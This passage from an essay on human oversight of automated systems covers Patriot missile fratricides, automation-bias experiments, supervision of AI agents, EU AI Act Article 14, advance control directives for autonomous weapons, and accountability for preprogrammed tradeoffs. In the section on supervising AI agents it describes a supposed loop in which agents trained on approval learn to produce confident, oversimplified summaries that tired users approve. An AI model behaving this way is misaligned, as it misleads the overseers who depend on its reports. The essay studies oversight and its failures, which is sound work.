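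Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the false target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

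US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Their matching reports made all of them more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts conflict over what the radars detected and whether anyone meant to fire. But Hawley says the order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to engage, which may explain part of the difference.

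Either account shows how a second look can fail. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile 1 time in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong together 1 time in 10,000. If the same interference misled both, they could be wrong together nearly 1 time in 100, and the second report would add almost no information. In Hawley's account, the pause also failed because one command both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. Separate controls would probably have preserved the pause.

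The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken 1 flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets, nearly a third of the total. Its setting was designed for a heavy missile attack and was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

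The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. At least eight of the nine engagements succeeded, and none of the nine incoming missiles did any damage. The board recommended giving operators more control over major actions. The Army briefing went further and urged crews to operate Patriot manually. After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. By luck, no more missiles came, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get approval, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

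Having people make the decisions instead of the machine would not by itself prevent such mistakes. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, and found that the ship's commanding officer had a poor grasp of the situation.

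### Why people miss mistakes they could stop

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Complacency* is the loss of vigilance after a system has worked well for a long time. In 2004 an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably, and he considers a badly trained crew equivalent to no crew.

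Drivers have the same difficulty. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Among 76 of the drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been explicitly told about the system's limits. The drivers who crashed saw the object but apparently didn't understand that they had to act.

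This result is a problem for the four conditions, because the drivers could see the road and had the right to brake, but they also needed to expect that the car might fail. Even drivers who do respond tend to respond late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off automation than when they drove themselves.

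More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to judge whether recorded heart sounds were normal. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant heard four blocks of ten recordings and could replay them as often as they liked. An AI system also gave its verdict. Participants had been told it was 96 percent accurate, but its actual accuracy was 90 percent in the first block, then 60, 50 and zero.

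The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, even though every block used the same ten recordings in a different order. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and these unaided answers did not get significantly worse. But these participants changed some correct answers to match the AI's, and in the last three blocks they would have done better without the AI.

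Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Answering first, a popular remedy for automation bias, didn't help here. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's verdict first.

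The last block may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, and few real systems start being wrong every time. But other experiments have found a similar problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Training in AI doesn't remove the bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with such training scored 85 percent with error-free advice and 73 percent when some of the advice was flawed.

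A supervisor can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. Suppose the machine is right a share a of the time, and the supervisor corrects a share c of its mistakes but wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. Together they are right

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

of the time, which beats the machine alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than af. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the supervisor catches half of its mistakes, the supervisor must wrongly override fewer than about 5.6 percent of its correct answers. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants scored 81 percent with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time.

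According to Medical Economics, a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA argues from such results that where AI consistently outperforms doctors, having people correct it will probably make care worse. One of the article's four writers, Vinod Khosla, invests in technology companies. The argument is sound if all mistakes are equally bad, but often they aren't. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent the few mistakes that would kill someone. When values conflict, a person who overrides the machine may be expressing a legitimate preference rather than making an error.

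### Supervising AI agents

AI agents that write code or handle email usually leave more time for a veto than a missile does, but they produce more than a person can check. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and each takes 30 seconds to check, a minute of its work takes five minutes to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents also weakens the skills that supervision requires. It applies what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they must step in.

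People who use agents have to supervise them while trying to do their own work. The agent keeps asking for permission, and many users stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could become a feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as success. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which makes users even less careful. They don't show that this loop has occurred.

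One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan the user has to follow as it unfolds. That seems right for long tasks with many steps. The comparison is fairer for short tasks, where the user can inspect the finished work and undo it, and these may not need constant supervision.

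### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Beyond Automation* explains that supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or interrupt the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, says these supervisors must have the technical means to shut the system down.

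Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. It covers the supervisor's authority and the safe state fairly directly, and the supervisor's information in part, but it sets no minimum time for a supervisor to react. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, moves it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

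The Act excludes military systems. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons that operators supervise are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The directive therefore requires less scrutiny of a weapon in some of the cases where a supervisor has the least time, presumably because the alternative is to let the attack succeed.

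Vague rules about human control can permit very weak supervision. For about 20 years, air defence units worked under a requirement of "positive human control" that, according to Hawley, nobody ever clearly defined. Officials could say they had met it when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

International statements are even vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A crew supervising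 a Patriot system in automatic mode would arguably satisfy both descriptions.

### Whether to rely on supervisors at all

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green says these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. Governments can then adopt flawed software because a person is nominally checking it, and avoid answering for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get democratic approval before using the algorithm.

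Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The law can encourage this exaggeration because some rights under the EU's data protection rules apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may therefore avoid them by giving a person a minor role. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has measured it. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better when it wasn't.

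That last finding is a reason to keep trying to make supervision work. Hawley criticises Patriot but supports automatic defences against mass attacks, and he thinks careful organisations can use them safely. He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people consistently perform well in dangerous, unpredictable conditions. Crews there stay wary and expect equipment to fail, unlike the drivers on the test track.

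Fewer alarms would help supervisors find real problems. Suppose a supervisor receives 200 alerts an hour, two of which are real, and can examine 20. Choosing at random, they will find an average of 0.2 real problems. If a filter removes 180 alerts, including an average of a tenth of the real ones, the supervisor can examine the remaining 20, which include an average of 1.8 real problems. The filter has to be good, though, because nobody will look at what it removes.

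Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep up their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the computer's identifications. The improvement was limited, and in 2017 Hawley reported that operators still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He thought training was still too short and the Army moved people on before they became experts.

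Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the work without AI. For AI agents, most of these ideas are still proposals. Another recommendation, that people record their own view before seeing the machine's, failed in the heart-sound experiment.

Designers can also slow the system down where a delay does little harm. An agent could hold an email for a minute before sending it, which gives a person more time to stop it. A missile battery can't do this during an attack, though it can use a more cautious mode when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber likely threats. Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the person stays involved and the machine does the monitoring. De Winter and colleagues tested this with a simulated car in which the person drives and the automation takes over only if they become distracted.

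Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors also make real ones less surprising. If a supervisor stops 14 of 20 planted errors in time, the organisation knows roughly how much protection it is getting and can meet Green's demand for evidence. If the supervisor stops only two, the organisation should restrict what the system may do by itself and stop presenting the supervisor as a safeguard, because otherwise that person may be there only to take the blame.

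## Whether a choice made beforehand can stand in for one made at the time

When a system acts too fast for a supervisor to stop it, the last people to make the moral choice are those who wrote the rule it follows. They may have made that choice months earlier, without knowing who would be in danger. How much respect their choice deserves depends partly on why they made it early.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. He will be awake and able to give orders, but he distrusts the judgement he will have by then. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) studies this as *precommitment*, or self-binding, which people also use against their own anger. Precommitment needs a special defence, which has to explain why Ulysses's earlier choice should override his later wish to be untied.

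Engineers set a car's risk limit in advance because nobody will have time to form a judgement when, for example, a van crosses the centre line. The limit therefore doesn't overrule a judgement anyone would have made at the time. A trading firm that forbids its staff to raise the day's loss limit is more like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected to choose badly once he heard the Sirens. The staff would have time to reconsider the limit, but the firm expects them to do it badly. This section is about choices like the engineers', which nobody could make later.

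Like Ulysses's plan, however, these choices also affect people who did not make them. Elster once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others, and Elster came to think this was too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Similarly, a car's risk limit applies to cyclists who have never heard of it.

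### Four reasons to trust an early choice

The case for choosing in advance has four premises:

1. People who choose in advance can deliberate calmly.
2. They can consult everyone the choice affects.
3. A rule treats like cases alike.
4. People who don't know which position they will occupy can agree to a rule that is good for all of them.

Each of the four claims is only partly true. If all were completely true, a choice made beforehand should usually have more authority than one made in a hurry.

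People who have time to deliberate don't always use it well. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) describes a study in which researchers asked 201 elderly people whether they would want a medical treatment. Twelve percent wanted it when the researchers described it negatively, and 30 percent when they described it positively. Over three-quarters of the participants changed their minds at least once when they read the same case in different words. A committee choosing how cars should pass cyclists could guard against this by answering each question in several wordings and distrusting any answer that changes.

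When there are months to spare, the people affected by a choice can be consulted, but someone has to organise it. A Patriot crew shot down a Tornado in 2003, and presumably no one had ever asked the airmen on board how broadly the system should define an enemy missile. A similar problem is who should set the weights a car uses in moral tradeoffs.

The third premise is true of the cases a machine can tell apart. A fleet that follows one rule won't give a cyclist less room because the driver is late or dislikes cyclists. But it will treat different cases the same way if its sensors can't distinguish them, and every car will repeat any mistake in the rule.

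The fourth premise would be strongest if people really didn't know their position. Suppose a rule lowers a cyclist's risk by 3 in a billion per trip and raises a passenger's by 1 in a billion. Someone who cycles on a share s of their trips and is a passenger on the rest benefits if 3s > 1 − s, which means cycling on more than a quarter of their trips. Someone who never cycles is worse off. If they imagined an equal chance of being the cyclist or the passenger, they would expect their risk to fall by 1 in a billion per trip and would accept the rule. Philosophers call this imagined ignorance a *veil of ignorance*. It is a good test of whether a rule is fair, but it doesn't show that the passenger actually agreed to the rule.

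Sometimes people really don't know beforehand whom a choice will harm. Before a cyberattack, nobody knows which patients will be on the ward where the hospital's software cuts off a computer, and most people could be among them. The assumption that people don't know fits war worst, because those who live near a likely target usually know it.

### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt's *advance control directive* is the most detailed proposal for giving advance choices proper authority. It would govern an autonomous system, such as a weapon or a cyber defence program, while people can't intervene. Devitt models it on advance medical directives, such as living wills, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

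A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. The commander would rehearse with the system in a slowed-down simulated battle, then set what the system may do and which conditions trigger each action. Simulations of very slow missions would run faster than real time to keep people's attention.

The directive would begin by describing the system and its weaknesses, the weather and terrain it suits, and the missions it may carry out. It would then set out the legal obligations and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates nearby. The remaining parts would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and the records the system must keep.

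Devitt wants the planning to cover what a system won't do as well as what it will. In one example, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat carrying civilians and could help, but helping might reveal its position. A commander who has never considered this situation has in effect left the civilians to whatever the software does by default. The commander could use a simulator to work through the question with time to think.

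One commander would prepare and sign the directive, and need to know the system intimately. More senior commanders would need only a summary of the main decision points but would accept ultimate responsibility. When contact resumed, the military would retrieve the system's records and use them to review what happened and write the next operation's directive. Devitt also says that a signature counts only if the commander had all the relevant facts, and that someone given information selected to serve another person's agenda has not chosen freely.

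The directive remains a proposal. Devitt uses Australia as an example but notes that the country has not committed to the idea, and reports no trial. Nobody yet knows whether commanders who rehearse in slow motion make better choices, or whether they would sign the directive after a few sessions because the operation was due to begin.

### How living wills have worked

Advance medical directives have been studied for decades, and much of the evidence is discouraging. Fagerlin and Schneider list five conditions for a living will to work, and argue that all five usually go unmet. A rule in software avoids some of these failures.

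| What has to happen | Living wills | Rules in software |
|---|---|---|
| People write one | About 18 percent of Americans had | A regulator or an army can require it |
| They know what they will want | Almost a third of preferences changed, in as little as two years | Just as hard |
| They express it clearly | Forms were too vague or too complicated | Hard, but simulation shows what a rule does |
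| It reaches the people who will act | Of 182 patients with living wills, 16 percent had the form in their hospital chart | The rule is already in the machine |
| Whoever acts interprets and follows it correctly | Relatives guessed patients' wishes no better after reading it | The software applies the rule as written |

Software therefore deals fairly well with the problems of delivery, but people still have to know what they want and say it. The history of living wills shows how hard saying it can be. Early living wills were so general that they settled little. Later ones were detailed questionnaires that asked patients more than they could understand. Reformers then asked patients about their overall values, which left doctors to work out what those values implied for a particular treatment. Anyone who writes rules for a weapon faces a similar choice between a general instruction such as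 "protect civilians" and hundreds of specific clauses. Unlike a patient, however, they can run the weapon in a simulator and see what their instructions lead to.

Following instructions exactly also has both benefits and drawbacks. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, a quarter of patients received care that was inconsistent with their living wills. In another, doctors and families waited to apply the instructions until the patient seemed hopelessly ill. The delay may have frustrated some patients' wishes, but it also gave people a chance to set aside an instruction that no longer made sense, a chance they lose when software applies instructions automatically.

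Fagerlin and Schneider would rather have patients appoint a relative or friend to decide for them, because that person will know more at the time than the patient could know in advance. This means consulting a substitute when the decision arises, and substitutes are not very accurate at predicting what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review that found they were right 68 percent of the time, with no significant improvement if they had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the tests use imaginary illnesses because researchers can't ask an unconscious patient.

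People who decide for others also tend to be overconfident about knowing their wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 older people in Switzerland thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners said. The share who were right ranged from 35 to 81 percent depending on the question, but more than 80 percent believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

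An analysis of 11 studies found that patients' preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same 71 percent of the time. The studies measured different things, but they suggest that an old instruction from the patient may be about as good a guide as a relative's guess. A living will helped emergency doctors who had never met the patient predict the patient's wishes more accurately, but it did not help spouses, children or the patient's own doctor. An automated system is in a similar position to the emergency doctor, because it has no information about people's values until somebody writes them down.

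### When people change

Even a clear instruction may conflict with what someone wants later. Margo was a real patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease who painted, listened to the same songs repeatedly and seemed very happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that she had, years earlier, signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. If she then caught a treatable illness, her doctors would have to choose between following the document and treating a patient who seemed happy.

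In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin held that a person with severe dementia is still the same person as before. Sergeant explains in *The problem of value change* (2024) that Dworkin thought the earlier wishes of Margo, a patient with dementia, should prevail because they expressed her *critical interests*, meaning her view of what made her life as a whole a success. Dworkin considered these interests more important than passing enjoyment. He also held that since Margo could no longer make a new autonomous decision, her last one still stood. Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard an instruction to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. In 2018, Dresser again defended limits on such directives, citing the duty to protect people with disabilities.

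Sergeant mostly favours the patient's later wishes. He rejects Karin Jongsma's argument that changes in values caused by dementia shouldn't count because the patient lost the old values without choosing new ones. Sergeant imagines a man who wants no life-extending care if he ever stops recognising his family, because he saw this happen to his grandmother. A car crash erases his memory of her illness, and he stops caring whether he can recognise his family. He didn't choose the change, but most people would respect his new wishes. Sergeant concludes that a value's weight depends on whether the person affirms it now.

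Unlike Margo, the public can reconsider its earlier choice. If people come to think that cars should give cyclists more room, they can say so and vote for it. Dworkin's argument for the earlier choice depends on the later person being unable to make a new one, so it gives no reason to keep a rule that the public has reconsidered and rejected. But nobody can reconsider during the one second in which a car must act, so the most recent considered choice is the best available. Jongsma's distinction still matters when a rule is renewed. A council that has grown used to close passes may no longer mind them, and it could be hard to tell whether its members changed their minds or just stopped noticing.

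The medical comparison is weakest on who bears the consequences. A patient who signs a living will is taking a risk with their own life. Dworkin defends people's right to do this even when they choose badly, as smokers do, because it lets them live by their own character. That right doesn't extend to a commander who signs a directive, because the directive mostly puts other people's lives at risk.

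Devitt acknowledges that the commander is in little physical danger, but argues that commanders risk being held legally responsible and suffering *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks might make commanders careful, but they don't give them the authority a patient has. A commander's authority has to come from somewhere else, such as the law or a government that answers to voters. Neither source includes the consent of civilians on the other side, so limits that protect those civilians can't depend on a commander's personal attitude to risk.

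### Surprises, expiry dates and premeditation

People who choose in advance will fail to foresee some things. Devitt quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's warning that no plan can be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Human officers can depart from a plan that no longer makes sense. If a machine could do the same, it would no longer be bound by the directive, but if it can't, it may carry out an instruction its author would have cancelled.

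A directive can reduce this problem by stating the conditions it was written for. Outside those conditions, the system stops relying on the directive and takes a fallback action. For example, a weapon authorised for open sea could hold fire near a fishing fleet. This works when the system can detect the unforeseen fact and holding back is fairly safe, but it fails when the sensors can't distinguish that fact from something expected, as when the Tornado's descent resembled a missile's.

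Rules set in advance should have expiry dates because people's values change. According to Fagerlin and Schneider, people often fail to notice that their own views have shifted, so a rule that lasts until somebody complains may stay in force after people have stopped supporting it. If 71 percent of choices stay the same over two years and change continues at that rate, about 16 percent would be out of date after one year and more than half after five. This estimate is rough, partly because some preferences return. In one study, patients wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a stay in hospital, but their wishes were almost back to normal three to six months later. Such temporary changes are also a reason to avoid rewriting a rule in the week after a shocking accident.

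Whoever sets an expiry date for a rule must decide what happens if nobody renews it in time. A taxi company can keep its cars parked until someone renews the rule. A ship under missile attack needs a working defence, so its rules should stay in force and a more senior officer should take over the overdue review. Devitt's directive partly avoids the problem because commanders would write a new version for each operation.

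The philosopher Patrick Lin raises a different objection in New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018). People may forgive a driver who panics and swerves into another car, because the swerve was a reflex without forethought or malice. If a self-driving car makes the same swerve, somebody scripted it or trained the software that produced it. Lin says this makes it "less like an innocent accident and more like premeditated injury", which both law and ethics treat more harshly.

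Lin is right that car designers can't plead panic, as a startled driver can. They had months to think, so people can fairly expect more care from them. But they are more like officials who set a speed limit knowing that some people will die at that speed than like someone who plans an injury. A person who plans an injury normally wants to hurt someone in particular, whereas designers don't know who will be involved and would prefer that nobody was hurt. Excusing a driver for panicking also doesn't help the victim. A company that made its cars swerve at random so that no injury would look planned would still be planning the randomness, and would probably injure more people.

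The comparison with premeditation is much closer for weapons, because a commander who authorises a weapon to attack a class of targets does intend to destroy them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the targets are legitimate and the precautions adequate, as it would if the commander ordered the attack in person.

### Programming what a person may not do

In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) argue that programming a machine is closer to creating a disposition than to acting, since the machine may never perform the programmed action or may perform it many times. They therefore reject the *Reduction to Acts Thesis*, which holds that programming a machine to do something in a given situation is permissible if, and only if, an impartial person would be permitted to do it there.

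One of their arguments is that a known policy can change how other people behave. They imagine police robots that respond to every kidnapping with enough force to kill both the kidnappers and the hostages. If everyone knows this, there may be no kidnappings, so programming the robots this way might be permissible. It would still be wrong for an officer to order such an attack once hostages had been taken.

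The example depends on the threat deterring nearly every kidnapping. Suppose that without the robots there would be ten kidnappings a year with one hostage each, and that one hostage in ten would die. The robots kill every hostage, so they save lives overall only if they prevent more than nine of the ten kidnappings. Francis and Karhu also think it can be wrong to program a machine to do something a person would be allowed to do. A hospital director might be right to pay a ransom to restore systems that patients need, but software known to pay every ransom automatically would invite more attacks.

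Their other main argument is about not knowing who will be harmed. Three unconscious patients with different blood types have the same disease, which will develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A robot can give all three a drug that would kill the patient who would otherwise have lived and save the other two.

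If a doctor knows which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means knowingly killing one person to save two, and most people would refuse. Before anyone knows the form, programming the robot to give the drug later lowers each patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming the robot is permissible, although it would be wrong for the doctor to give the drug.

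One objection is that the programmer already knows everything the doctor will know later except the victim's name. If killing the one patient would be wrong whichever patient it was, arranging it now seems wrong too. Francis and Karhu answer by splitting the drug into three, each affecting only one patient. Giving the first patient his drug halves his own risk of death and changes nothing for the others, much like a dangerous operation that is safer than the illness. The same is true of the other two, and giving all three drugs is equivalent to giving the original one. The reply is strong because it is hard to say which of the three patients the programmer should have refused to treat.

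A procedure can still be wrong even if it gives everyone good prospects. The philosopher Johann Frick describes a machine that picks ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. This seems monstrous even if the gamble is good for each child beforehand. Frick's explanation is that every step of a procedure, including the steps a machine carries out, must be justifiable to each person at the time of that step.

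Francis and Karhu reply that only human actions need justifying, so the question is whether someone may start the machine. They change the example so that pressing a button kills ten random children at once, and doctors later study the bodies, a use to which none of the children had objected. In this version, no machine identifies the victims before they are killed, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong. They suspect that the real wrong is killing children to use their bodies. They claim only that a policy that improves everyone's prospects has something in its favour, which other reasons may outweigh.

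A car company could use this argument only for a rule that lowers the risk to everyone it affects, cyclists included. If a rule protects passengers by endangering cyclists, the cyclists can object before anyone knows which of them a car will hit. The company also cannot say that such cases are too rare to matter. Francis and Karhu calculate that if each of 100,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a certain kind of dilemma, the chance that none of them meets it is about 0.0045 percent.

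The argument also faces a problem if somebody can still intervene. A nurse who learned which patient the drug was about to kill would have the same reason to stop the robot that the doctor had for refusing to give the drug. The robot's designers could predict that she would stop it, so programming it to give the drug would be pointless. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to cases where nobody can override the program later. Alternatively, the fairness of the original gamble might give the nurse a reason to let the robot continue, just as people who have held a fair lottery should usually accept the result.

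Judging the policy rather than the individual act suits a car with one second to act, since nobody could intervene. It suits a missile battery less well if the operator has a minute to decide and can stop the shot. An operator who can see whom the next shot will kill has to judge that particular shot, regardless of what the people who wrote the policy could have agreed to in advance.

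## Who answers for a tradeoff that was chosen in advance

People can have the right to choose a rule and still never have to answer for it. If a self-driving car keeps to its risk limit and injures a cyclist, the cyclist may want the people who set that limit to explain their choice. But those people may have changed jobs, and the company may reply that the software worked as designed.

### What accountability means

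Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines *accountability* as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspectorate. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include fines, prison, a ruined career, or just having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Bovens considers possible consequences essential, because without them the actor is only providing information.

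Being accountable for a harm is different from causing it, deserving blame for it, or owing money for it. Suppose a council decides how much room cars must leave when they pass a bicycle, and a car that keeps to the rule clips a cyclist who has slipped on ice. The car is part of the cause. Its insurer may be legally liable to compensate the cyclist, even if nobody did anything wrong. Blame would require somebody to have acted badly. The council is accountable if it has to justify its choice of distance to people who can question and penalise it, whether or not it chose well.

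Publishing a planner's weights, as the Munich researchers did, makes them transparent, but by this definition it doesn't make anyone accountable for them, because nobody has to defend them to anyone in particular. Bovens treats accountability as coming after the fact, but notes that some ministers must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels, and may have to change it if the committee isn't convinced. A car company could justify its risk limit in the same way before releasing the software.

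### Whether the person who chose in advance can answer for it

There is a simple argument that choosing in advance preserves accountability. A person consulted live is accountable because others can identify who chose and know that this person understood the options. Both can also be true of someone who chose months earlier. A committee chair who studies three policies and approves one is as easy to find as a remote agent who presses a button, and has probably understood more.

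The weak point is the claim that the chair knew what they were choosing. They approved a policy that covers many cases, most of which they never looked at. Suppose one kind of encounter happens once in every 10,000 passes. A fleet that makes a million passes will meet it about 100 times, but a committee that reviews 2,000 randomly chosen simulated passes has an 18 percent chance of seeing it.

The chair can still answer for how the committee searched for cases, including whether it deliberately looked for rare ones and what it decided the car should do in situations it hadn't anticipated. The chair can also answer for the overall spread of injuries by saying how many the committee expected under each policy and why it chose the one it did. This would tell an injured cyclist why the rule seemed reasonable, but the chair could not explain why that cyclist in particular was chosen to bear the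 risk, because nobody made that choice.

Often no single person made the choice. In the Munich planner, one person might choose the weights, another the power γ that determines how much the worst injury counts, and a third the crash records behind the injury formula. Bovens calls this the *problem of many hands* and describes four ways for a forum to decide who answers. It can hold the organisation responsible, start with the person at the top, hold any member responsible for everything, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds the last approach the most morally adequate, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to carry out. Committee members often leave before anyone can see that their rules worked badly.

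Combining these approaches seems best for a car's weights. The company would have to explain the policy and pay for the harm, and a named senior person would sign for the choice. Engineers would answer only for what they personally did. But the signature is worth little if the person who signs doesn't understand the settings.

The person who approves a system may not notice a tradeoff expressed as a number, which is a serious risk. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone can't settle what counts as safe, because the people affected may disagree and there may be no agreed standard to discover. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better than the other, though the choice between them may matter very much. If two ways of sharing risk are on a par, an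 engineer can't defend a weight by pointing to the calculation, because somebody had to choose the weight before doing the calculation.

Designers can make the choice visible by labeling each setting, such as γ, with how the car would behave. Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to give the people affected a way to challenge such choices, which would help when the committee has missed something.

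The argument for advance selection overrates live consultation in one respect. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that officials who review an AI system's output under time pressure may be present without judging anything. A remote agent with half a second to decide would be identifiable but would have understood almost nothing. For a car in an emergency, then, a well-informed committee chair is probably more accountable than the remote agent. The comparison is different for the reservoir, because a council has time to look at the actual case.

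### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. People normally hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. Either is responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among suitable alternatives. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adapting to its passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The lift had changed its own settings, so its maker could not have predicted the wait.

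Choosing a tradeoff in advance helps settle who answers for it if the software stops learning before a committee approves it, because the committee can then test the same version that will drive the car. It helps less if the committee approved only the weights used in training, since the committee could fairly say that it never approved the behaviour they produced.

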